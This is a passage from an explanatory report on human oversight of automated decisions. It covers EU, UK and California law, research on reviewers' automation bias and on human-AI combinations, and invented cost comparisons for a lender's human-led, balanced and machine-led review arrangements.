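A second ruling, in February 2025, held that when a person demands an explanation, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. If it considers these a trade secret, it must put that claim before an authority or a court and cannot simply refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met this standard. For the self-employed carpenter, a letter saying that a model had rated him as high risk would probably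 not be enough. It would have to explain how his irregular income affected the score.

### A fine for Uber, and a possible change to the rule

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The case began with a complaint by 171 French drivers. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when their customer ratings fell below a threshold (IO+, *Uber fined €825M*, 2026). No person took part in the decision, and Uber did not properly tell drivers that it was automated, so they had little chance to contest it.

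Uber intends to appeal. It says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022 (Nairametrics, *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026). It also says people now take part in such decisions and drivers can challenge them (Biçer, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, 2026). None of these reports shows whether those people prevent many wrongful deactivations.

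Article 22 had not changed by early November 2026, although the European Commission had proposed a new wording a year earlier. The proposal would let a company rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the decision. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that national governments had agreed their position on the wider package of changes.

That position is not law. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The changes listed there include clearer rules on pseudonymised data and a longer deadline for reporting data breaches, which Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives as 96 hours. The list does not include a change to Article 22, but the final text still could.

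### What the EU AI Act requires

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the tools and working conditions of the people who oversee certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness or select job applicants.

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to put in place. The overseers must be able to:

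- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. A lender that develops its own AI is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties.

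These articles allow all three models. They require that someone be able to override the system, but not that a person approve each case. They also set no minimum time per case, so the lender could give its reviewers training, authority and a well-designed screen, and still leave them three minutes for each application. A regulator might call that inadequate support, but would have to argue this without a legal minimum to cite.

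The duty concerning automation bias is weak for a different reason, which is that a provider can make overseers aware of the bias without reducing it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not stop professionals from following a biased system.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which could remove it from some of the most serious uses.

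Suppose such a system produces 100 false matches, and each checker would wrongly confirm 20 of them. Both would confirm only 4 if their mistakes are independent, but as many as 20 could get through if the same close resemblances mislead them both. Requiring both to agree also loses more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10 percent of true matches, 19 percent are lost when their mistakes are independent.

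The word "separately" matters because someone who sees that a colleague has already confirmed a match is likely to look less carefully. Even if the two never talk, both know that the machine proposed the match, which may influence their judgment. Green cites a study in which London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the actual rate.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the changes final approval in June. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to credit scoring, hiring and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The governments' October position concerns other laws and does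 not change these dates. Until December 2027, an EU lender's main obligations on automated decisions come from the GDPR.

### Different rules elsewhere

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Unlike an organisation in the EU, one in the UK can now make significant decisions by machine without first showing that a contract, a law or the person's consent allows it. It must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

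California's privacy regulator completed its rules in 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in matters such as employment and housing. They define human involvement more concretely than the European guidelines. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

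An employer whose staff read only an applicant's score would fail the second part of this test, so California would treat its process as automated. The employer would then have to notify applicants before using the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

AI agents raise a different problem, because the person affected by the decision may be the one who sent the agent. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would cover agents that buy things for consumers. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would have to choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet criteria they set, such as a price above some limit.

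These options closely match the human-led, balanced and machine-led models, and the consumer could switch between them at any time. But if a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a contract, the provider would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. The proposal excludes financial services from these rules, so it would not affect the lender. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text.

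| Rule | Human-led | Balanced | Machine-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Outside the rule if review is meaningful, though a score from another company may be inside it | Needs a legal ground and safeguards for the machine's share | Needs a legal ground and safeguards for every significant decision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Allowed, with trained overseers | Allowed, with trained overseers | Allowed, with trained overseers |
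| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match | Machine cannot settle matches alone, unless an exception applies | Not allowed, unless an exception applies |
| UK law since February 2026 | Outside the rule if involvement is meaningful | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data |
| California, from 2027 | Outside the rule if the person passes all three tests | Notice and an opt-out or appeal for the machine's share | Notice and an opt-out or appeal throughout |
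| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Consumer confirms every contract | Consumer confirms some | Consumer confirms none, except where the agent's provider has a conflict of interest |

The law places the lightest duties on human-led decisions, except in the AI Act's general rules. An organisation that wants to avoid the heavier duties can add a reviewer to a machine-led process and call it human-led. Regulators have tried to prevent this by requiring "meaningful" review, which is hard to define and even harder to inspect.

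### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be meaningful. He argues that all three approaches are flawed because they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

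Restricting "solely" automated decisions achieves little because organisations can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving reviewers discretion does not solve the problem either, because people often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Meaningful review is supposed to combine the power to override with an understanding of the system and attention to all the relevant facts. Green argues that the power to override often makes decisions worse, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that training does not eliminate automation bias.

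Second, Green argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve one. If the score does change sentences, it has to be good enough for that purpose. The court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough by pointing to the judge's discretion.

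Companies can use the same reassurance to sell a product. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. It advises readers to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports this.

Green proposes a two-stage institutional review, rather than letting governments run algorithms without human oversight. In the first stage, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests.

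If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show through experiments that they can. Green suggests starting with members of the public, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who will do the work. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, including whether their overrides affect racial groups differently.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

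His case is convincing where organisations have never tested their reviewers, but it does not show that all human oversight fails. He uses the term to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, so his case does not cover payment limits, monitoring or the power to suspend a system. Even this narrow kind of oversight has sometimes worked. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms.

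Institutional review also depends on people. A city council may be no better at judging an experiment than a clerk is at judging a score, and a well-funded supplier can produce an impressive report. But the council has weeks rather than minutes to decide, and it can reject the whole system. A private lender has no electorate to consult, but its board or regulator could demand the same evidence before the lender starts using a system.

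### Conditions under which oversight can work

Some researchers accept much of this criticism and ask what oversight would need to succeed. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, identify four conditions. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, enough self-control to choose a course of action and follow it through, and intentions that fit the role.

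The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on these conditions in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper for organisations that automate decisions. The paper does not interpret the law, but its cases show how each condition can fail.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but in practice they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

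In the Basque Country, police officers and judges received a score for the risk of severe violence by a partner, but many reportedly had too little training to interpret it. Someone who cannot interpret the score cannot sensibly rely on it or explain why they are setting it aside.

Tiredness, distraction or fear can undermine self-control. The EDPS treats self-control as a matter of agency and warns that people may hesitate to override the machine because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. The lender creates this fear if it investigates every override that goes wrong but never investigates a reviewer who followed a wrong recommendation.

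Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when reviewers' intentions don't fit the purpose of oversight. From 2016 to 2019, the government matched tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because internal targets rewarded volume. Their employer had given them a different goal from the one that oversight required, so the reviews could fail without staff wishing anyone harm.

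Most of the remedies are therefore up to the organisation. The EDPS asks for sufficient time, decent working conditions, training that includes examples of the system failing, and protection for people who override it. It also recommends outside audits of how heavily staff rely on the output. One such audit, of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS recognises that this may reflect justified trust in the tool. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume the decision is automated and organise their oversight accordingly.

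The paper also suggests having a second person check critical decisions. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, neither person knows what the other decided, so the first judgement doesn't influence the second. The lender could not afford either check for all 10,000 applications, but it could use a parallel check for a few large loans.

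These conditions are a better guide than the word "meaningful", because an organisation can check for each one. They are necessary but do not guarantee good results. A reviewer with time, training, authority and the best intentions may still overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. The EDPS says that empirical evidence must drive the design of oversight, which brings it close to Green. The main difference is that Green would presume that oversight fails until an agency proves otherwise, while the EDPS assumes that organisations will use oversight and tries to improve it.

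### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the person closest to the machine often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, an operator in this position has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

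Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers for following a poor procedure. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he and the suppliers had far more influence than the detective over whether the police used it.

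The people at the top can also claim credit when the same system works. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by saying it was only a second opinion that staff had to review. Taking both statements at face value would mean crediting the algorithm for good results and blaming staff for errors.

The fatal crash in Tempe is a harder case because the operator was partly at fault. She wasn't watching the road, but Uber had weakened the other protections. Prosecutors later charged her and not the company. Under Elish's idea, the nearest person can be partly at fault and still carry more of the blame than their control over the outcome would justify.

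Blaming one person also leaves the cause in place. If Uber had dismissed this operator and changed nothing else, the next one would have had the same long, uneventful drives and the same silent one-second pause before braking. The EDPS recommends asking why the system left an operator with too many alerts or too little guidance, and not only why the operator didn't stop it.

### Dividing responsibility

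The AI Act gives duties to providers and deployers but does not divide the deployer's duties between its managers and reviewers. A fair division is based on what each could have known and changed.

| | Before use | During use | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the system, states its limits, builds in ways to override and stop it | Investigates reported faults and warns customers | Defects in the design, and limits it knew about but did not disclose |
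| Deploying organisation | Justifies the use, funds enough review, appoints trained overseers | Monitors results, informs people, corrects wrong decisions | The decision itself, towards the person it affects |
| Manager | Sets workloads, targets, thresholds and rules for overrides | Measures how well review works and acts on warnings | Workloads nobody could manage, bad targets and ignored alarms |
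| Reviewer | Learns how the system works and where it fails | Examines cases in the time available, overrides on evidence, reports faults | Carelessness or misconduct, given enough time, information and authority |

Suppose the human-led lender wrongly refuses the carpenter. The lender owes him a correction and an explanation whatever the cause, which it can investigate afterwards. If the software marked his income as unreliable because the developer had tested it only on salaried people without disclosing this, the developer is responsible. If the developer had disclosed the limit and the lender used the software for self-employed applicants anyway, the lender is responsible. A manager who allowed three minutes for a file that takes fifteen is responsible for that choice. If the reviewer had fifteen minutes and the authority to approve the loan but never opened the bank statements, the reviewer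 is at fault.

Several of these can be true at once. When parties share the fault, none should escape responsibility by blaming the others, so the organisation has to answer to the applicant first. It can then recover its costs from the developer if the contract allows it.

A reviewer's signature on a wrong decision is weak evidence against that reviewer. The lender's reviewers miss 360 of the AI's errors every month, and each of those decisions has a reviewer's name on it. A manager who disciplined people by counting those names would mostly punish whoever handled the most files. To show that one reviewer was careless, the manager would need to compare reviewers who had similar cases and the same amount of time, for example by their results on planted errors. If all of them miss 60 percent, the manager should look for causes in the workload, the screen and the AI before looking at the staff.

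In some cases, such as Michigan's wage averaging, better reviewing could not have helped because the rule itself was wrong. Whoever wrote or approved the rule is responsible for such an error, and so is anyone who kept the rule after the first successful appeals. An organisation can make this clear in advance by recording who approved each rule, threshold and workload, as well as who signed each decision.

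## How to compare the three models for a given decision

An organisation that records who approved its arrangement should also be able to explain why it chose that arrangement over the others. It can start by estimating how many errors would remain under each arrangement and how much of people's time each would take, then put a price on both.

### The lender's options side by side

In the human-led version, the invented lender's reviewers check all 10,000 recommendations, and 548 decisions end up wrong. In the balanced version, the AI decides 8,000 applications and the reviewers get 12 percent of the other 2,000 wrong. In total, 480 decisions end up wrong. Both versions use all 520 hours, because the balanced lender spends its last 20 hours checking some of the AI's decisions.

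In the machine-led version, the AI decides every application and reviewers re-examine only the 368 that the software flags. At half an hour each, this takes 184 hours. The software fails to flag 420 errors. If reviewers get 20 percent of the flagged cases wrong, that adds about 74 errors, for a total of 494. The 20 percent, also an invented figure, is higher than the 12 percent in the balanced version because flagged cases are harder (the AI gets almost half of them wrong).

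| Arrangement (invented figures) | Errors | Review hours | Cost at 500 per error | Cost at 2,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 600 | 0 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Human-led | 548 | 520 | 294,800 | 1,116,800 |
| Balanced | 480 | 520 | 260,800 | 980,800 |
| Machine-led with exceptions | 494 | 184 | 254,360 | 995,360 |

At 500 per error, the machine-led version costs least. It leaves 14 more errors than the balanced version but saves 336 hours, worth 13,440. For any two arrangements, the point at which the more careful one becomes worthwhile is

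break-even cost of an error = extra cost of people's time / errors that the extra time prevents

Here that is 13,440 divided by 14, or 960. If an error costs the lender more than about 960, the balanced version is cheaper.

Small differences in how well people work can also change the ranking. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Change (invented figures) | Human-led | Balanced | Machine-led | Cheapest |
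|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 294,800 | 260,800 | 254,360 | Machine-led |
| Reviewers get 11% of the 2,000 hard cases wrong, not 12% | 294,800 | 250,800 | 254,360 | Balanced |
| Reviewers get 25% of flagged cases wrong, not 20% | 294,800 | 260,800 | 263,360 | Balanced |
| Human-led reviewers overturn 1% of correct answers, not 2% | 247,800 | 260,800 | 254,360 | Human-led |
| The lender pays for all 520 hours whatever it does | 294,800 | 260,800 | 267,800 | Balanced |

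A change of one percentage point in how often reviewers replace correct answers with wrong ones moves the human-led version from last place to first. The lender would struggle to detect that change, since even a test with 1,000 planted cases measures this rate only to within about 0.9 points. The lender should therefore treat the ranking as provisional and find out which assumptions it depends on before reorganising anyone's work.

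The last row matters because the machine-led version saves money only if the lender stops paying for the spare hours or puts them to good use. The 184 hours also exclude time spent supervising the AI. The saving disappears if monitoring, audits and practice take 161 hours a month more than in the balanced version, and a single audit of 300 unflagged cases takes 150 hours.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

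The lender example assumes, favourably, that the human-led process makes fewer errors than either the AI or the reviewers would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

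The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Experiments | Combination compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
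| Choosing among fixed options | The better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text | The better of the two | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI alone | The better of the two | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | The better of the two | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

How to use the first two rows depends on whether a person must make the decision. If the law or the public requires it, the organisation should compare the combination of people and AI with people alone, and AI help usually looks worthwhile. If the organisation is free to automate, it should compare the combination with AI alone as well.

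The last two rows show the largest difference. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, while people with AI help reached only 69 percent. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI again 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, though they did not test this directly.

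A lender whose AI outperforms its reviewers is in the less promising group, so the lender's assumption that review removes 52 of the AI's errors needs testing.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested older systems. They also provide more evidence about human-led decisions than about the other models, because a person made the final choice in over 95 percent of the systems. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results varied greatly across experiments, and the analysis left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

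### Why advice failed to help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how good advice can fail to improve decisions. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers compared each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

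The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' answers closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history did make their answers more accurate, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

The average combined two opposite effects. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent although both had looked at the same X-ray. If a faint shadow worries the radiologist and also raises the AI's estimate, that estimate adds little new evidence, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice becomes too worried.

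The lender's reviewers could make the same mistake. The carpenter's irregular income raises the AI's estimate of his risk. A reviewer who also notices it may take the estimate as confirmation and become more confident than the evidence justifies.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, using a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For one condition, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases. In most cases, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The lender's break-even figure of 960 works the same way, since the right division depends on what a mistake costs.

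The AI in this experiment came from research published in 2019, and the radiologists had only fifty examples to learn how it behaved. With more experience, they might weigh its advice better. Agreement with five specialists is also an imperfect test, because the specialists can be wrong. The better results in the Swedish breast screening trial do not contradict these findings, since the software there also decided how many people read each scan.

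### Automation, assistance or deferral

Few studies have tested all the main options on the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026; first released in 2025) did so with fact-checking. First, 1,501 people judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, aided by probability estimates from GPT-4o. The researchers used the results to predict which arrangements would work best, then tested five of them on 2,000 other people.

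| Arrangement | Closest model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI | None | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's estimate | Human-led | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of only three possible estimates | Human-led | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything (calculated, not tested) | Machine-led, without exceptions | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | Balanced | 74.7% |
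| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | Balanced | 74.9% |

The balanced arrangements did best because people and the AI were useful on different statements. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50 percent, it was no better than a coin toss, while people got 62 percent right. When its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people who could see it would have done better by following it. In the best arrangement, the AI decided those statements alone, which also cut people's average time per statement by more than half.

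Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, nearly all the benefit came from sending each statement to the right decider. A lender could take this as a reason to send its reviewers the 2,000 hard applications without a recommendation, which would also avoid swaying them.

People erred mainly by trusting their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own evidence fairly well but discounted the AI's. Training that works for one group of reviewers may therefore not help another.

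The researchers also calculated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. Alone, it classified 86.4 percent of the statements correctly. If people made every decision after seeing its estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. The best arrangement would still send people 13.9 percent of the statements, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o. It would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o.

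No one has tested these last figures with people. They assume that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as participants did to GPT-4o's in 2024. They also depend on the answer key, and when the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's supposed mistakes, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous key. The participants were members of the public judging statements they could look up, so the results may not carry over to trained staff with private information.

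The same pattern appears in the lender's figures. If its AI improved from 6 percent errors to 1 percent, the software would flag 228 applications and miss 70 errors. Reviewers who still got 20 percent of flagged cases wrong would leave another 46 errors, for a total of 116, compared with 100 without any review. Exception handling removed 106 errors a month with the old AI but would add 16 with the improved one, so the lender has to repeat its comparison whenever it changes the AI.

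### What the sum leaves out

A list written for British defence planners names seven kinds of factor that affect how much of a decision a machine should make: the situation, time, information, technology, law, risk and trust. The lender's calculation covers information and technology only through the error rates, and risk only as an average cost. Because the list doesn't weight the factors, the lender can't use it to choose an arrangement, but can use it to check for factors the calculation leaves out.

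An average cost is a poor measure of risk when a few errors do irreversible harm. If one error in every thousand costs the lender an extra 500,000, the average cost of an error doubles to 1,000, which makes the balanced version cheaper than the machine-led one. If that one loss could bankrupt the lender, even the new average understates the danger. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that keeping people involved in high-risk tasks may be worthwhile even when AI is better on average, because people can help prevent rare but severe mistakes. The lender would need to check that its reviewers do catch those mistakes.

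The total number of errors also doesn't show which applicants are affected. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's applicants are self-employed, and 120 of the balanced version's 480 errors fall on them. Their error rate is 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for everyone else. If the machine-led version's 494 errors fell evenly, the rate for self-employed applicants would be about 5 percent. The lender might reasonably accept 14 more errors in exchange for a fairer distribution, but it can only make that choice if it counts errors separately for each group.

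The lender also loses 10 per application for each day an applicant waits. If every application that a person handles takes one extra day, waiting costs 100,000 a month in the human-led version, 20,000 in the balanced one and 3,680 in the machine-led one. The balanced version is then cheaper than the machine-led one only if an error costs more than about 2,100. When a decision has to be made within seconds, such as whether to stop a car, there may be no time for a person to approve it.

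Some published frameworks try to simplify the choice by matching the arrangement to the level of risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend active human involvement for medium and high risks, and monitoring for low ones. Afroogh and colleagues also consider how complex the task is. They would let AI handle simple, low-risk work alone. In complex, high-risk work, a person would lead and the AI would argue against that person's decision. For example, if an analyst wants to approve a large business loan, the AI might look for reasons to refuse it.

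Neither framework has been tested, and both tend to rest on the assumption that more human involvement makes a risky decision safer. The radiology experiment is a reason to doubt this, because advice from an uncertain AI made professionals' judgements worse. Afroogh and colleagues also cite health care research in which it was sometimes best to avoid AI altogether for the patients whose risk was most uncertain. A high-risk label is a good reason to look for stronger evidence, but you can't tell from the label which arrangement the evidence will favour.

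### Whether some decisions are owed a human judgement

Many people believe that a person should decide certain matters, such as whether to send someone to prison or take a child into care, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. A person can listen to an objection, recognise a circumstance that no form covers and take moral responsibility for the result. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that AI should support professional judgement in criminal justice and health care, because algorithms may not fully capture the ethical complexity and human dignity involved. On this view, the way a decision is made can mistreat someone even if the outcome is right.

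People's preferences also matter. Afroogh and colleagues point out that patients often value the human contact and emotional support of doctors and nurses, even when an AI could diagnose them equally well or better. They think such preferences can outweigh efficiency.

The opposing view is that a less accurate human decision also wrongs people. If the lender's reviewers worked alone, they would get 800 applications wrong, 200 more than the AI. An applicant who is wrongly refused still goes without the loan, even if a human made the decision. The stakes are higher in court. A judge's personal attention does little for an innocent person who is jailed when a more accurate method would have kept them free. Defenders of human judgement have to explain why the people harmed by these extra errors should accept them.

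The disagreement depends partly on whether the decision calls for a prediction or a moral judgement. Whether a borrower will repay is a prediction, and later events can show who was right. How severely someone deserves to be punished is a moral judgement, so accuracy has no clear meaning and no outcome data can settle it. The argument for a human decision is therefore much stronger for moral judgements than for an ordinary loan.

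The case for human involvement is weakest when the human's part is a formality. A reviewer who signs a carpenter's loan refusal after three minutes, without opening his bank statements, has not listened to him or considered his circumstances. The carpenter gets neither the machine's full accuracy nor a person's judgement. The lender could do better on both counts by letting the AI make the prediction and offering every refused applicant a conversation with someone who can change the result. Some applicants would prefer a quick answer from a machine, and this arrangement gives them one. Where the law requires human involvement, the lender has less choice.

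### When the arrangement changes without a decision

The chosen arrangement may not last. Suppose the lender's reviewers find that the AI is nearly always right and begin to approve its recommendations faster. Their manager notices they have spare time and assigns them more applications, so they have less time for each and rely on the AI still more. Each step seems reasonable, but after a year approval may have become automatic. The lender then bears the cost of the AI's 600 errors and still pays 20,800 in wages. The total cost is 320,800, more than any option in the first table.

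Experimental evidence makes this first step plausible. In the fact-checking study, people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. Human review also became less common at the software company where AI multiplied the number of code changes.

Software settings can have the same effect. If the lender's system automatically approves any recommendation that nobody has acted on for two days, the human-led process becomes a machine-led one with a veto when reviewers are too busy to keep up. A machine-led process can also become human-led if exceptions grow to fill the reviewers' month.

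Three measurements can reveal such a change early. Each can also move for a harmless reason, so a manager should investigate before acting.

| Sign | Possible change | Harmless explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| The override rate falls | Reviewers approve automatically | The AI has improved |
| Time per case falls | Reviewers have stopped opening the documents | The screen is clearer, or the applications are simpler |
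| Supervisors or software block more overrides | Reviewers have lost the right to choose | New reviewers are overriding without good reason |

The override rate is more informative when the lender compares it with the number of mistakes the AI makes. Its reviewers normally change 428 recommendations a month. If they changed only 100 while the AI still made 600 mistakes, they would catch only one mistake in six even if every override were correct.

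Average time per case can mislead. A reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on one application and fifteen seconds on each of the next ten averages about a minute and a half, even though those ten got no real reading. The lender should count the cases that reviewers finish in less time than it takes to open and read the bank statements.

Blocked overrides are the easiest sign to miss, since most records show only final decisions. If a reviewer tries to approve the carpenter's loan and a supervisor restores the refusal, the record may look as if everyone agreed with the AI, so the system has to log the attempt as well. Blocked overrides may also fall because reviewers have stopped trying, as staff might in the Polish employment offices where some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

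### Evidence before authority moves

Before giving the AI more authority, the lender needs to know how well the AI does alone, how well people do alone, how well they do together and what the right answers were. The AI's test score covers only the first of these. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a theoretical model for cases where all four are available. In the model, the AI's capability and the overlap between its evidence and the worker's determine whether the two together do better than either alone, whether the AI's help makes decisions worse, or whether the decision should be automated.

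The lender could begin with a silent trial, in which the software records what the AI would have decided while the current process continues. This would show where the two disagree without affecting applicants, but it would not show how reviewers behave under the new process. The next step would therefore be a live trial on one type of small loan, with applications randomly assigned to the old or new process. The lender should decide in advance what result the new process must achieve, both for all applicants and for each important group. It would also have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, to learn whether refusing them would have been right.

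A live trial can detect large differences much more easily than small ones. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, the lender would need about 33,000 applications, more than three months' worth, to distinguish the human-led version's 548 errors from the balanced version's 480. Distinguishing 480 from 494 would take about 740,000 applications, or six years' worth, and the AI would have changed many times by then. Testing both arrangements on the same old loans would require fewer cases, but no practical trial is likely to separate them on errors alone, so the lender may as well choose between them on hours, fairness and how easily it can undo a mistake.

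Taking authority away from the AI should require less proof than granting it. The lender can suspend the AI on a strong suspicion and restore it only after tests.

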